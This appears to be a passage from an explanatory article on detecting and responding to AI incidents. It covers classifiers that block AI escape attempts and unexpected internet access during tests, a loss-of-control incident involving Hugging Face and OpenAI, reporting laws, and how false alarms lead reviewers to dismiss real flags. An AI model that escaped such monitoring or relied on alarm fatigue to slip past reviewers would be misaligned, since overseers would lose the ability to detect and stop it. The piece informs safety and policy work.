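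Anthropic has gone further toward automatic stopping, at least for single tasks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors internal cybersecurity tests for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to monitor the models continuously and end any test that exceeds its agreed limits.

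None of this covers an open-weight model running on somebody else's computers, where the first warning would have to come from a victim, as it did in July. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

Laws requiring companies to report incidents to governments would help less than they seem to, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But it counts a loss of control as such an incident only if someone is killed or injured, so it might not have required a report about the Hugging Face incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

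Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. It was still unclear on July 23 whether OpenAI had also told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment to The National (2026) that day. A shared government contact point might have connected the two companies' evidence sooner, but only if both had reported what they saw.

### The price of false alarms

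A monitor that looks for very rare events will mostly raise false alarms, even if it is accurate. Anthropic found six runs that had reached real organizations among the 141,006 it reviewed. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the rest would have raised 141 false alarms, or 96 percent of its total. If it had wrongly flagged only one in every 10,000, 14 of its 20 alarms would still have been false.

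Checking 141 false alarms for half an hour each would take about 70 hours of staff time. The greater danger is that people who see so many false alarms begin to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that this had happened in a related part of its work, where reviewers wrongly cleared some flawed training tasks that its monitors had flagged. OpenAI's 30-minute rule guards against this by making a pause the default. But it also gives tired responders a reason to call an alarm false, since that is the only way to keep the work going.

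Pausing an internal test by mistake does little harm. It doesn't strand anyone, as false alarms in aviation have, and staff can restart the test once they understand what happened. Longer pauses are more disruptive. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the breach, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

A false alarm about a model in public use would be much more disruptive, because stopping the model could interrupt thousands of businesses. A company might reasonably want stronger evidence before stopping it, or let software suspend one suspicious account automatically and leave the decision about the whole model to people. But those people would face the same choice as FAA officials in March 2019, with customers depending on the product and only partial evidence that it was dangerous.
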